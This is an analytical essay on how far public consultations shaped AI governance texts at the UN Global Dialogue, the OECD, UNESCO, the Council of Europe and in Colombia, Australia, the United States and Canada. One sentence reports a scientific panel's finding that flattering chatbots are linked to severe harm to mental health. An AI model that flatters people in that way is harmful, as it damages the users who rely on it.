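*Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the co-chairs from Global Partners Digital and 31 other organisations (2026), dates the draft note to two weeks after the invitation and four weeks before the deadline. The deadline may not have been strict, since Paula Westenberger, a specialist in intellectual property law at Brunel University of London, dates her *Response to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Consultation* (2026) to 7 May. If the UN accepted late answers, the draft came more than four weeks before the call actually closed.

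CCG, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, and GNI, a coalition that includes companies and civil society groups, pointed out in their joint submission that the draft note had appeared after the form (CCG and GNI, 2026). They answered in terms of the resolution's seven themes because the form used those, and added that they supported the four clusters.

In the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, the co-chairs say they drew on informal consultations, bilateral discussions, exchanges with stakeholders and side events. The note doesn't list written submissions separately, and few could have arrived in two weeks. People who attended a consultation between January and March may therefore have influenced the clusters, but most of those who used the open form were too late to do so.

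The note was still a draft, so the better test is whether it changed, and it barely did. All four clusters remained, and only two of their subtitles were different on a United Nations web page that was live in May. The cluster on opportunities had covered "societal, cultural and economic dimensions" and now covered "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions", which is the resolution's list. In the cluster on safety, "responsible and interoperable approaches" became "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", also the resolution's terms. Somebody may well have complained that the draft left out ethics and language, but a diplomat who preferred the agreed text would have asked for the same correction. KAS's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* describes a meeting at which the co-chairs reported that member states had received the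 draft well.

States had therefore fixed the themes in August 2025, and the co-chairs had grouped them before most respondents wrote.

The programme changed more. The draft put government statements straight after the opening ceremony and the scientific panel's report at the end of the morning. The final programme, posted on eTrade for all, put the panel before the governments. The title of the main plenaries also changed, from "Advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches" to "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches", which sounds rather less like regulation. Neither programme gives a reason for these changes, so they could have come from respondents, governments or the secretariat.

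### What "safety first" can mean

In the tally ITU reported, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A few weeks after the meeting, Tanner and colleagues used this split as a discussion question for officials and experts.

The split is probably real but less precise than it sounds. Respondents ticked up to four themes without ranking them, so the theme that came "first" was presumably the one with the most ticks. A theme can come first without being anyone's main concern. If six of ten respondents care most about human rights, four care most about open-source software, and all ten also tick safety, then safety comes first with ten ticks.

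Respondents who ticked safety also meant different things by it. CCG and GNI wanted the UN to look beyond nuclear and biological risks and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy, including the treatment of workers who label data for AI companies. A respondent worried about engineered viruses would have ticked the same box but might have disagreed with them on nearly everything the UN should do about it.

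Even so, the tally can be compared with the outcome. The co-chairs' summary runs to 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Its central finding is a list of four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI's promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
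- The divides between countries in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and the investment needed to close them.
- Respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI, and in particular the protection of children.
- The need for international cooperation that includes stakeholders other than governments, with the UN as a place to hold it.

The governments' favourite theme has its own area on the co-chairs' list and is mentioned in another. Safety, the favourite of most other groups, has no area of its own, although risks and harms to children appear. The co-chairs were listing points of agreement rather than priorities, and the summary may well discuss safety elsewhere.

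Disagreement among states might explain the gap. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars published on EJIL: Talk!, compares the statements that delegations made in Geneva. It finds that delegations called for coordination but said very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a risk to peace and security. They were even more clearly divided over human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan and Türkiye also left out human rights.

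Yet the list included human rights and left out safety. All states had accepted both themes in the resolution, so that agreement can't fully explain why the co-chairs included one and not the other. The list was closer to what governments had ticked than to what everyone else had.

### Requests and what became of them

A tally of themes only shows broad preferences. Several respondents also made specific requests, and these are easier to follow.

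The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil society submission, called agreed definitions of "AI red lines" a critical outcome for the meeting. The red lines would mark uses of AI that are unacceptable anywhere. After the meeting, the alliance and four other coalitions sent the co-chairs a longer version of this request in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked for the summary to call for bans or moratoria and to name examples, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build. They also asked for a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing AI, and for the UN to name AI's environmental footprint explicitly.

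Other requests were about procedure. Global Partners Digital and the other signatories asked for at least half of the discussion time to go to non-governmental participants, for a civil society liaison to help the co-chairs, and for reports explaining how the co-chairs had dealt with each contribution. CCG and GNI wanted working groups between the 2026 and 2027 meetings and public summaries of how input had affected outcomes. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments".

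The table sets the main requests against what states had settled in 2025 and against the co-chairs' four areas of convergence.

| Request | Already in the resolution's themes or plans? | In the four areas of convergence? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the process after July 2026 | Yes, with a second meeting in 2027 | Yes, in general terms |
| Involve stakeholders other than governments | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
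| Define red lines | No | No |
| Make precaution the baseline | No | No |
| Explain how input was used | No | No |
| Name AI's environmental footprint | No | No |
| Protect children from AI | No | Yes |

The list condenses a longer summary, so a request missing from it may still appear in the other pages. But the list does show which points the co-chairs were ready to present as common ground. States had already accepted these points before the call opened, except for child protection.

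The clearest example is the most popular request, that the process continue beyond July. More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for this, and the UN presented it as a point of consensus. The UN has scheduled the next meeting for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. But the General Assembly had planned that meeting in August 2025, seven months before the call for submissions opened, so counting these requests as successes would credit them with a decision that had already been made. What happens after May 2027 is still undecided, since participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report said the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. Respondents who wanted a permanent forum, or working groups between meetings, can't yet tell whether they have succeeded.

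Requests about participation had a similar result. The co-chairs endorsed "multistakeholder engagement", which the resolution had already promised, and in the draft note they had planned for a government and a stakeholder to co-chair each thematic discussion. The specific requests had less success. The final programme scheduled two hours for the government segment of the opening plenaries and one hour for the mixed segment. The five coalitions complained afterwards that direct exchange between governments and everyone else had been limited. On explaining how input was used, the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a side meeting right after the Dialogue were still asking for more openness about how the agenda and inputs took shape.

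Red lines seem to have been left for later. Participants at the same side meeting listed them among commitments to work on before 2027, and in August Aneja and Gupta were still calling on the UN to produce enforceable ones.

Child protection wasn't among the resolution's seven themes, so the 2025 text can't explain its place on the list. The five coalitions had asked for particular attention to children in education. But powerful actors were also raising child safety. In June, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies adopted a declaration on the safety of minors online, which covered chatbots among other things. The Secretary-General proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge when he opened the Dialogue. The scientific panel had reported links between flattering chatbots and severe harm to mental health, and was planning a brief on children.

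The environment was also missing from the seven themes, and CCG and GNI raised it in answer to the form's question about what the themes left out. The Secretary-General urged in Geneva that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030, and the panel was planning a brief on the environment, but the issue did not make the list. One visible difference from child protection is the G7 declaration. Another is that hardly any government will object to protecting children, while many want data centres and have to power them somehow. Two cases can't prove much, but they fit the idea that a new issue gets onto the list when governments already want it there.

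Matches in this process also call for caution because many requests came from overlapping groups. The Delhi research centre signed the April letter, sent a submission with GNI, and contributed to the July report through a joint initiative. A request that appears in all three documents therefore doesn't come from three fully independent sources.

The second is that experienced respondents deliberately copy the UN's language. Global Partners Digital and the other signatories cite resolutions by paragraph number and insist that their recommendations "are not novel demands". This is sensible because diplomats find it hard to reject a sentence their own government has approved. But it also makes influence nearly impossible to see, because a phrase in the final text may have come from the letter or from the resolution it quoted.

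### Whether the Dialogue is meant to decide anything

The organisers could reply that this is the wrong test, because the Dialogue is meant to bring countries into the discussion and put issues on the agenda. They argue in the UN's opening release, carried by IT-Online, that countries with advanced AI sectors have written most of the rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. According to the Global Network Initiative, Estonian co-chair Rein Tammsaar told the side meeting that the Dialogue's core achievement was creating a UN platform. Some participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion agreed that the Dialogue had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to influence AI governance.

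This is a good argument for the meeting, but a weaker one for the call for submissions. A small country's government gets its seat whether or not anyone reads the submissions. If the purpose is to include people as well as states, the organisers would need to show that the submissions reached someone who used them. In June the UN described the submissions as "grounding the process in broad and diverse perspectives", which is too vague to check.

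Inclusion is also hard to measure. Just after the meeting, the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, and EJIL: Talk! more than 4,200. These figures may refer to different things, such as registrations and attendance. US participation is similarly unclear. Aneja and Gupta criticise the country's absence, but Tanner and colleagues report that it took part at working level and that a White House adviser gave a speech.

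Aneja and Gupta accept that the UN can bring people together and give weight to civil society's concerns, but they object that it has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms under discussion and suggested remedies, so another place to talk doesn't address what is missing. They want the UN to separate questions that still need debate from harms that are already well documented, and to draw up firm expectations for the latter, such as mandatory disclosures by AI companies.

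It isn't clear who would make those expectations mandatory. The General Assembly works largely by consensus on such matters, and most of the leading companies are based in the United States or China. Aneja and Gupta partly answer this by suggesting that the Dialogue give national regulators practical tools, such as procurement standards and incident reporting systems. A submission could then lead to an obligation if it shaped a UN text that a government later wrote into its own law. That route is long, and the respondent would have no way to track the submission's progress along it.

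The Center on International Cooperation expects the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas, which would go further than the first summary. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! think one recurring theme, universal access to AI technology together with the ability to govern it, could lead to commitments. This theme is close to capacity-building, which only governments put first.

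## OECD, UNESCO and Council of Europe: drafts before and after consultation

The UN's 2026 Dialogue produced only a programme and a summary to compare with what people had asked for. The OECD, UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and the Council of Europe have each written longer texts on AI over several drafts, and outsiders had some part in all of them.

### How the OECD wrote its AI principles

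In May 2019 the OECD's member countries adopted a set of AI principles as a Recommendation of the Council, the organisation's highest body. The principles are not legally binding, but they have had wide influence. According to OECD (2024), a report to ministers on how countries had used the principles, both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty adopted their updated definition of an AI system.

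A short drafting history accompanies the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In May 2018 the committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, civil society, trade unions and universities joined the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee used the group's paper to write a draft, approved it in mid-March and passed it to ministers, who adopted it two months later. The OECD calls this process participatory, but its history describes no open call.

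Outside organisations took part through four standing bodies that the OECD recognises: Business at OECD (BIAC), the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), a civil society council (CSISAC) and a committee for the internet's technical community (ITAC). The *List of participants in the OECD Expert Group on AI (AIGO)* shows who came through which body. A technology policy director at Microsoft held a business seat, and Marc Rotenberg, head of the American privacy group EPIC, held a civil society seat. The OECD also invited some people directly, including a co-lead of DeepMind's ethics unit.

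These members had an advantage over anyone answering a call for input, because they wrote the paper that the committee would start from. The OECD says in its abstract of that paper that the group's work "informed" the draft Recommendation, the same word the UN uses for its 2026 submissions.

When ministers adopted the OECD principles, both civil society and business claimed a share of the credit. CSISAC's *AI Artificial Intelligence OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) gives civil society groups a "key role". USCIB (2019), an American business association, wrote that its members had "contributed directly" and stressed that the principles "are not prescriptive". Both could be right, since the text has a good deal of human rights language and no binding duties. But neither organisation named a sentence it had put in or kept out, so outsiders can't check either claim.

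Rotenberg thought that seats like his were not enough. EPIC (2018) reported that he told an OECD meeting in November 2018 that the public must have a chance to take part in developing AI policy. A year later, in IGF's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the transcript of a conference session, a speaker for the OECD said that many kinds of stakeholder had helped develop the principles, but that the result was an agreement between governments.

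Governments were even more central to the 2024 revision. The OECD sent a questionnaire to the delegates of its AI working party in December 2023, and ministers adopted the new text in May 2024. Seventeen respondents answered a question about the main opportunities of generative AI, but only seven answered the one about its main risks. Most of them picked disinformation and threats to cybersecurity.

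Both concerns appear in the revised text. Under it, those who build and run AI systems should address "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI", and a line that mentioned only "safety" risk now covers "safety and/or security risks". This is unsurprising when the same governments answer the questionnaire and adopt the text.

In the version that applied until May 2024, the OECD said that people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The new version adds the sources of the data, but asks developers to provide the information only "where feasible and useful". The OECD calls this a clarification. Companies worried about having to explain their models would have liked the new condition, but the OECD doesn't say in its list of changes who asked for it.

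### A seat compared with a submission

The 2018 expert group grew into a permanent network, whose terms of reference (OECD, 2024) show how membership differs from submitting comments to a consultation. Each of the four standing bodies can appoint up to two members to each expert group, the same number as a member country. The groups meet online every six to eight weeks, and their members can propose agenda items and comment on papers between meetings. The co-chairs try to reach a position that nobody opposes, but can accept one that a broad majority supports.

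The same document has one sentence about people who answer open calls, promising that their comments "will be carefully considered and analysed". It also tells members not to reopen a question after a comment period has closed unless the group agrees that new information justifies it, so a member can at least argue that there is new information.

| | Standing seat | Open call |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nominees of the four bodies, and experts whom the OECD invites | Anyone who hears about it |
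| How often | Every six to eight weeks, for a renewable year | Once, usually for a month or two |
| What they see | Working papers, in confidence | The draft or questions that the OECD publishes |
| Following up a point | At the next meeting | No set way |
| What outsiders see | At most a recap without names | Sometimes the submissions, sometimes a summary |

The restriction in the last row makes it hard to compare the two groups' influence. Members are not allowed to release the papers they receive, so the public record contains the least evidence about the people best placed to change a draft.

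Taking part in a consultation doesn't guarantee success either. In February 2026 the OECD published guidance for companies on finding and dealing with harm their AI systems may cause. In the foreword, the OECD credits an expert group of over 100 people and feedback from TUAC, BIAC, CSISAC and OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations. Two of those four publicly expressed disappointment with the result. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC objects that the guidance names none of the specific risks to workers and ignores collective bargaining. OECD Watch, after two years of advocacy, makes much the same complaint about human rights and the environment in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*.

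OECD Watch praised the guidance's emphasis on involving affected people, while TUAC thought it reduced involvement to sharing information and consulting. But both organisations, which had privileged access, asked for the missing list of harms and failed to get it. Their request was more clearly rejected than those made in open calls usually are, because both had seen drafts and could say what was missing. OECD Watch had also raised concerns in Paris about proposed changes to the draft, so it knew that others wanted to change the text.

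The standing bodies struggle with short deadlines too. In a Joint Statement on Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct Stakeholder Engagement, Business at OECD, TUAC and OECD Watch asked for a normal comment period of four weeks on drafts from that working party, which helped oversee the AI guidance. They wrote that short deadlines, some near holidays, had limited what they could usefully say. Business and labour rarely agree on much at the OECD, so the complaint is probably justified.

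### The OECD's open calls

The OECD also consulted the general public, from 31 May to 30 June 2021, on a framework for classifying AI systems, which officials can use to describe a system and the policy problems it may raise. OECD (2021), the consultation draft, invited people to comment on the text or to try out the framework on a real AI system in a five-minute online survey. In a later presentation, the OECD counted more than 850 comments and survey responses. This total doesn't show how many people took part, because it combines surveys with written comments and one organisation can make many comments.

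The OECD's page of *Comments received on the OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* names 22 contributors whose written feedback the OECD found "particularly noteworthy", including Intel, the Canadian government and EPIC. The OECD doesn't explain what made a comment noteworthy, and the list leaves out BSA, a software industry group that sent its comments on the last day (BSA, 2021). The OECD thanks respondents for feedback that led to "significant revisions and improvements", but doesn't list the revisions.

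One change is that the draft described AI systems along four dimensions and the final version has five. The new dimension is "People & Planet", which is listed first in the abstract reproduced by the Living Library. Several of the named contributors campaign on privacy or AI safety and may well have asked for it. But more than 60 experts also worked on the framework, and there had been earlier tests. The January notes in *OECD Classification Framework* (2021) recommend changes based on more than 100 trial classifications by paid online workers. The fifth dimension could have come from any of these sources.

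The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2022) made the narrower objection that the draft sorted criteria into "core" and "optional" by how hard they were to assess, which made the quality of a system's data optional even though it mattered for two of the OECD's principles. The OECD had asked respondents about this division. The OECD's page names the people who wrote the objection but includes no reply to it. According to OECD (2022), the committee approved the final framework by written procedure on 13 January 2022, half a year after the call closed.

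The OECD handled a smaller call in 2024 more openly. It concerned the thresholds beyond which an advanced AI system would need extra safeguards. A threshold could depend on the computing power used in training, what the system can do, or the estimated risk of harm. The announcement, *Seeking your views public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, listed six open questions and said that the results would "inform further research, analysis, and products".

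Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that 45 participants answered the call, but their appendix has 47 entries. They had also surveyed 166 invited experts and wanted the call to add views that the survey might miss, but it reached some of the same people. They count three people who took part in both, although four names appear in both published lists, including that of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

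Two analysts read the answers and drew up a list of topics. Each labelled every answer independently, and they then settled their differences, so Schuett and colleagues could report how many people made each point. Twenty-five called computing power an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted thresholds based on it to complement other kinds. Only three thought that such thresholds were enough alone, and four strongly opposed them. The summary doesn't break these numbers down by type of respondent. The researchers did so for the expert survey, in which people from companies were much less supportive than others of using computing power to pick out systems for closer scrutiny.

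Participants in the call recommended 79 publications and other resources. The project's own partners had drafted the two papers mentioned most often (11 and 8 times), so the papers' popularity is weak evidence of what the wider public was reading.

The OECD's open call on thresholds provides some of the better evidence in its record that a consultation influenced a text. None of the 98 statements in the expert survey mentions how autonomously an AI system can act. Eleven participants in the open call raised it, and the executive summary then includes autonomy among the possible bases for thresholds. An expert may also have suggested it, since the experts could add remarks in their own words, but the open call probably contributed to its inclusion.

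It went into a research paper, though, and no government had promised to set a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a later discussion that the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute held at the AI Action Summit with experts from Google DeepMind, Meta, the nuclear industry and elsewhere. The participants did not settle what should happen when a system crosses a threshold.

In an OECD pilot, twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft form for reporting how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and specialist AI auditing firms, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The pilot ended on 6 September 2024 and the G7 received the results twelve days later. Digital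 Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* dates the OECD's public report to 23 December. Perset and Fialho Esposito write in *How are AI developers managing risks?* that the form came into use in February 2025.

The testers could influence the form but not the code, which G7 leaders had endorsed in December 2023. Anyone who wanted different principles had to ask for them earlier, for instance in the European Commission's short consultation on eleven draft principles. In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, Davies asked for an additional principle on involving affected communities in the oversight of AI. The UK government wrote that the OECD would help to refine the form but didn't say how, so its statement is not enough to link any change to a tester.

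### UNESCO: the public first, then the states

UNESCO first invited public comments on a complete draft of its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The draft was then with governments for more than a year before member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021.

| Period | Who was working on the text | Input |
|---|---|---|
| March to May 2020 | 24 experts | None yet from the public |
| June to early September 2020 | The same experts | Public comments on the first version |
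| September to December 2020 | Member states, which sent proposals | The experts' revised draft |
| January and February 2021 | UNESCO's secretariat | Comments from 48 states and two observers |
| April and June 2021 | Negotiators for the member states | The secretariat's draft |

The experts wrote their first version in about six weeks. UNESCO (2020) said they would keep revising it until early September and that it did not necessarily represent the views of member states. The public could influence this text, but the experts revising it had no power to adopt it.

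UNESCO's consultation drew a very large response by the standards of AI policy. It received more than 800 online answers, and about 500 people took part in regional meetings and another 500 in workshops, some of which brought citizens together to deliberate. UNESCO counted more than 50,000 comments. If they had all come from the online answers, each answer would have contained about 60, so the figure must count separate remarks on individual passages.

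The online call closed on 31 July (Computer Weekly, 2020), about five weeks before the experts were due to finish. Split evenly, the 50,000 comments came to more than 2,000 for each of the 24 experts. They could hardly have read that many in the time without staff to sort and condense them first. As with the UN's tally, whether an unusual suggestion got through depended on whoever did the sorting.

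Individual UN agencies used the online form, but the agencies also had another channel. The UN High-Level Committee on Programmes' *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020) came out of a separate meeting on 29 July. The experts received it as one short document from a body they knew, which is much easier to take in than 50,000 comments.

The states then sent what UNESCO (2021) calls "concrete proposals on how to change the text", and the secretariat spent two months incorporating them. Talks followed on 26 to 30 April and 21 to 25 June, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021).

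Comparing the first version with the adopted text therefore mixes the effects of the public consultation with those of the later stage. The May 2020 version had eleven principles, and the adopted Recommendation has ten. Only changes already in the September 2020 draft could have come directly from the public consultation. Later changes went through a government or the secretariat, even if a member of the public had suggested them first.

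Some apparent successes of the consultation also began before the call for comments. UNESCO had told the experts, before they started drafting, to cover AI's effects on the environment, labour markets and culture. The adopted text asks those who build and use AI to promote a flourishing environment, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). An environmental group that had asked for this in July 2020 could count it as a match, even though the environment was already in the experts' instructions.

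The published totals show that UNESCO listened widely, and the experts did revise their draft afterwards. They don't show which comments made a difference.

### The Council of Europe closes the drafting room

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, set out to write a binding treaty on AI. A participant recalls in Verfassungsblog (2023) that for two years civil society observers attended every meeting of its first AI committee and worked with government delegations and the secretariat. The observers didn't get all they wanted, but the committee's final report outlined the basic elements of the treaty.

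A second committee began negotiating in 2022. Companies and civil society groups could again attend but not vote, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. But that September, the United States proposed moving the drafting to a group limited to states that might join the treaty.

Different kinds of observer confirm that civil society groups were excluded from the drafting group. The International Chamber of Commerce's report on the committee's January meeting (ICC, 2023) says that Canada and the United Kingdom supported the proposal and that the committee never formally approved it by consensus. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) records that in July the civil society observers wrote to the committee's chair that they deeply regretted their exclusion. They kept their places in the wider committee. Biometric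 Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* names several of the organisations affected, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials.

The reason for the change is less certain because it is reported second-hand. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes the news site Euractiv, which reported that the United States wanted "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Euractiv's anonymous sources added that the secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded the proposal in the minutes as if it were a committee decision. The Verfassungsblog article also cites the Council's 2001 Cybercrime Convention as a precedent.

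The usual diplomatic argument for closed drafting is that a government can give up a position more easily if nobody at home knows it held one. But in a human rights treaty, the concessions may affect the people the observers were there to speak for. The secrecy did not last, because Statewatch published the first full draft with the states' comments. In that respect, the public record is better for the Council of Europe than for the OECD, where delegates' comments stay inside the organisation.

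### Whether the treaty would cover companies

The most contested question was whether the treaty would bind private companies or only public authorities. By June 2023 the United States was leading a push to leave companies out, as Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported. States discussed several options that would let each country limit the treaty to its public authorities. A coalition of civil society groups demanded in an open letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally. It also opposed a blanket exemption for national security.

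The dispute peaked in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) describes a stalemate in which the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The threat mattered whether or not they could vote in the committee, because the Council wanted countries outside Europe to join the treaty.

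The treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a compromise. Article 3 requires each party to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address" the risks, but can choose whether to apply the treaty's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Parties don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security.

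Civil society therefore lost on equal coverage and on national security, while the United States had to accept some mention of companies. The EU also had strong reasons to resist a purely public-sector treaty, since its AI Act applies to companies. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the discussions and that the EU needed a treaty that would not conflict with the Act. The two would probably have agreed on something close to Article 3 even without the open letter.

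The letters may have strengthened delegations that already agreed with them. Showing a larger effect would require an example of a government that changed its position after hearing from civil society. When the stalemate came, the groups had been outside the drafting room for about a year. Companies were formally outside it too, although ICC saw Meta and Microsoft at the full committee's January 2023 meeting, and companies can also lobby governments at home.

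In *Battle in Strasbourg*, Müller presented a joint statement by AlgorithmWatch and ten other organisations as a counterweight to both corporate lobbying and narrow state interests. Under the final text, each party has to declare how it will deal with companies, so such groups can raise the question again with each national government that joins.

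## National cases: what governments did with the comments

National governments usually write the final text themselves, so it should be easier to see what they did with comments than at the UN or the OECD. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation. They judge that Australia, Colombia and the United States were all unresponsive, which seems to confirm these low expectations.

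That verdict fits Colombia best. It looks too harsh on Australia, and for the United States it rests partly on a mistake.

### Colombia's six days

Colombia's science ministry closed its call for comments on Tuesday 6 February 2024 and released the final roadmap the following Monday. That gave officials three full working days, enough to read 73 forms but very little time to rewrite the roadmap and get it approved. The ministry still wrote in the final version that citizens' feedback had "improved" it, partly through technical suggestions and proposals for new lines of innovation.

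Aaronson and Moreno found that the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and that the ministry hadn't marked any changes. When they asked about this in 2025, the ministry answered that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but it didn't name any. It also said the consultation was meant to "validate and enrich" the problems, objectives and priorities in the draft, so officials had probably settled the main choices already.

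The final version may still contain small unmarked changes. The draft, the answers and the final version were all published, so someone could compare them line by line, but the ministry left that work to outsiders.

### Was Australia unresponsive?

Australia replied much more fully in its interim response of January 2024. Officials said that requests for specialised oversight had contributed to the creation of a Temporary Expert Advisory Group, which would help design safety requirements for AI. They also promised to explore a permanent advisory body. The temporary group worked until 30 September 2024.

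By Aaronson and Moreno's own account, the Australian government read the submissions, identified some it was acting on and created a temporary body of roughly the kind people had asked for. Yet they write that none of the governments "really took the comments they received and changed policies". They don't define "responsive" precisely. If they mean a change in the law, the temporary body falls short, but then they have no category for anything between acknowledging a comment and legislating, even though most of what a consultation can realistically achieve is in that range.

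Australia seems to have been responsive, but it is unclear whether the submissions had any influence. The only evidence that they led to the expert group is the government's own explanation, and a government that wants safety requirements will probably appoint experts to write them anyway. The same request may also have come up at the live events. Planning documents from before June 2023 could show whether the department already intended to set up such a group.

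### The American endnotes

The claim about the United States comes from *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025), an earlier paper by Aaronson, one of the two researchers. She examined the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) 2024 request for comment on open AI models and concluded that the agency's final report included no details about the public response. When she tried to ask NTIA staff why, they cancelled the conversation.

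NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes its findings as "based in large part on this feedback" and quotes dozens of comments by name, mostly in its endnotes. One endnote cites 17 comments on "marginal risk", the risk that an open model adds beyond that of closed models and existing technologies such as search engines. The commenters include Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NTIA also used marginal risk as its test for assessing open models.

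The agency's head, Alan Davidson, had also been fairly specific in public. Aaronson and Moreno write that he didn't discuss what the agency had heard in his March 2024 speech. But Aaronson's earlier paper quotes the same speech, in which Davidson named two lessons, that marginal risk is important and that models fall along a "gradient of openness" instead of being simply open or closed. Both ideas are in the final report, and an endnote on the second cites eight comments.

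Of the three countries, the United States offers the best evidence that comments contributed to a text, but it isn't proof that they influenced it. The agency also cites an academic paper from March 2024 that sets out the marginal-risk framework. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the paper, led one of the 17 comments, so officials could have got the idea from either the paper or the comment. Davidson gave his speech six days before the call closed. A joint letter from civil society groups, which the agency lists in the same endnote, is dated four days after the speech, so at least some of the support arrived after he had publicly embraced the idea.

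Comments also mattered when they disagreed about a fact, which a count of requests would not show. NTIA had asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy put the gap at about a year and a half and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year, while Meta thought no general estimate was possible. NTIA recommended that the government monitor this gap, which it called the "policymaking runway". That was a sensible response to the disagreement, although no commenter could claim it as a victory.

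On the main question, the agency concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open models, but it left open the possibility of restricting them later. Most commenters supported open models, so they got roughly what they wanted. But Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported making powerful AI models open source and 47% opposed it. If the comments influenced the agency, they may have moved it away from public opinion.

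Aaronson's complaint still has some force. NTIA published no tally of views and no chapter explaining which requests it had turned down, so a reader has to reconstruct its use of the comments from the notes. Individuals sent about three-quarters of the comments, but the notes cite few of them. The two endnotes on marginal risk and openness contain 25 citations of comments, and only one is to a person commenting alone under his own name, Michael Weinberg. NTIA had promised in its call for comments to use the responses in its report to the President, and it kept that promise mainly for organisations.

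### How Canada sorted 64,600 answers

Canada received far more comments when it asked for views on a new national AI strategy in October 2025. In 30 days, more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, according to *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by ISED, the federal industry ministry. The average participant answered fewer than six questions. An official who spent two minutes on each answer would have needed about 2,150 hours to read them all, more than a year of full-time work. The government originally planned to publish the strategy by the end of 2025, two months after the consultation closed.

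The ministry therefore had language models do most of the sorting. It first used SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool, to analyse keywords, topics and sentiment. It then ran the answers through its own classification pipeline, which cleaned them and assigned them to themes and subthemes. The pipeline used Command A from the Canadian company Cohere and three small models from American companies: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. Staff checked at several stages that the categories made sense and that the pipeline sorted at least 90% of answers successfully.

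Opinions differ on whether the ministry disclosed enough. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, credits it with being open about its use of AI. She notes that it consulted research experts about the method and said it had followed the federal guide on generative AI. The technology news site BetaKit was less satisfied. Its April 2026 article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* pointed out that the ministry hadn't released its prompts or explained how it measured success. When BetaKit asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, the minister's office referred it to the summary and the data file and didn't comment on the weighting.

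The 90% figure is hard to interpret without those details. If it applies to individual answers, as many as 6,460 could be in the wrong category. This hardly matters for a theme that thousands of people raised, but it can hide a rare one. Suppose that 646 answers, or 1%, contain an unusual request. The pipeline finds 90% of them (581) and wrongly adds 1% of the other answers (640). More than half of the answers in the category would be mistakes, even though the pipeline had classified almost 99% of all answers correctly for this request. An official who looked at a few examples might reasonably conclude that the category was not a real theme.

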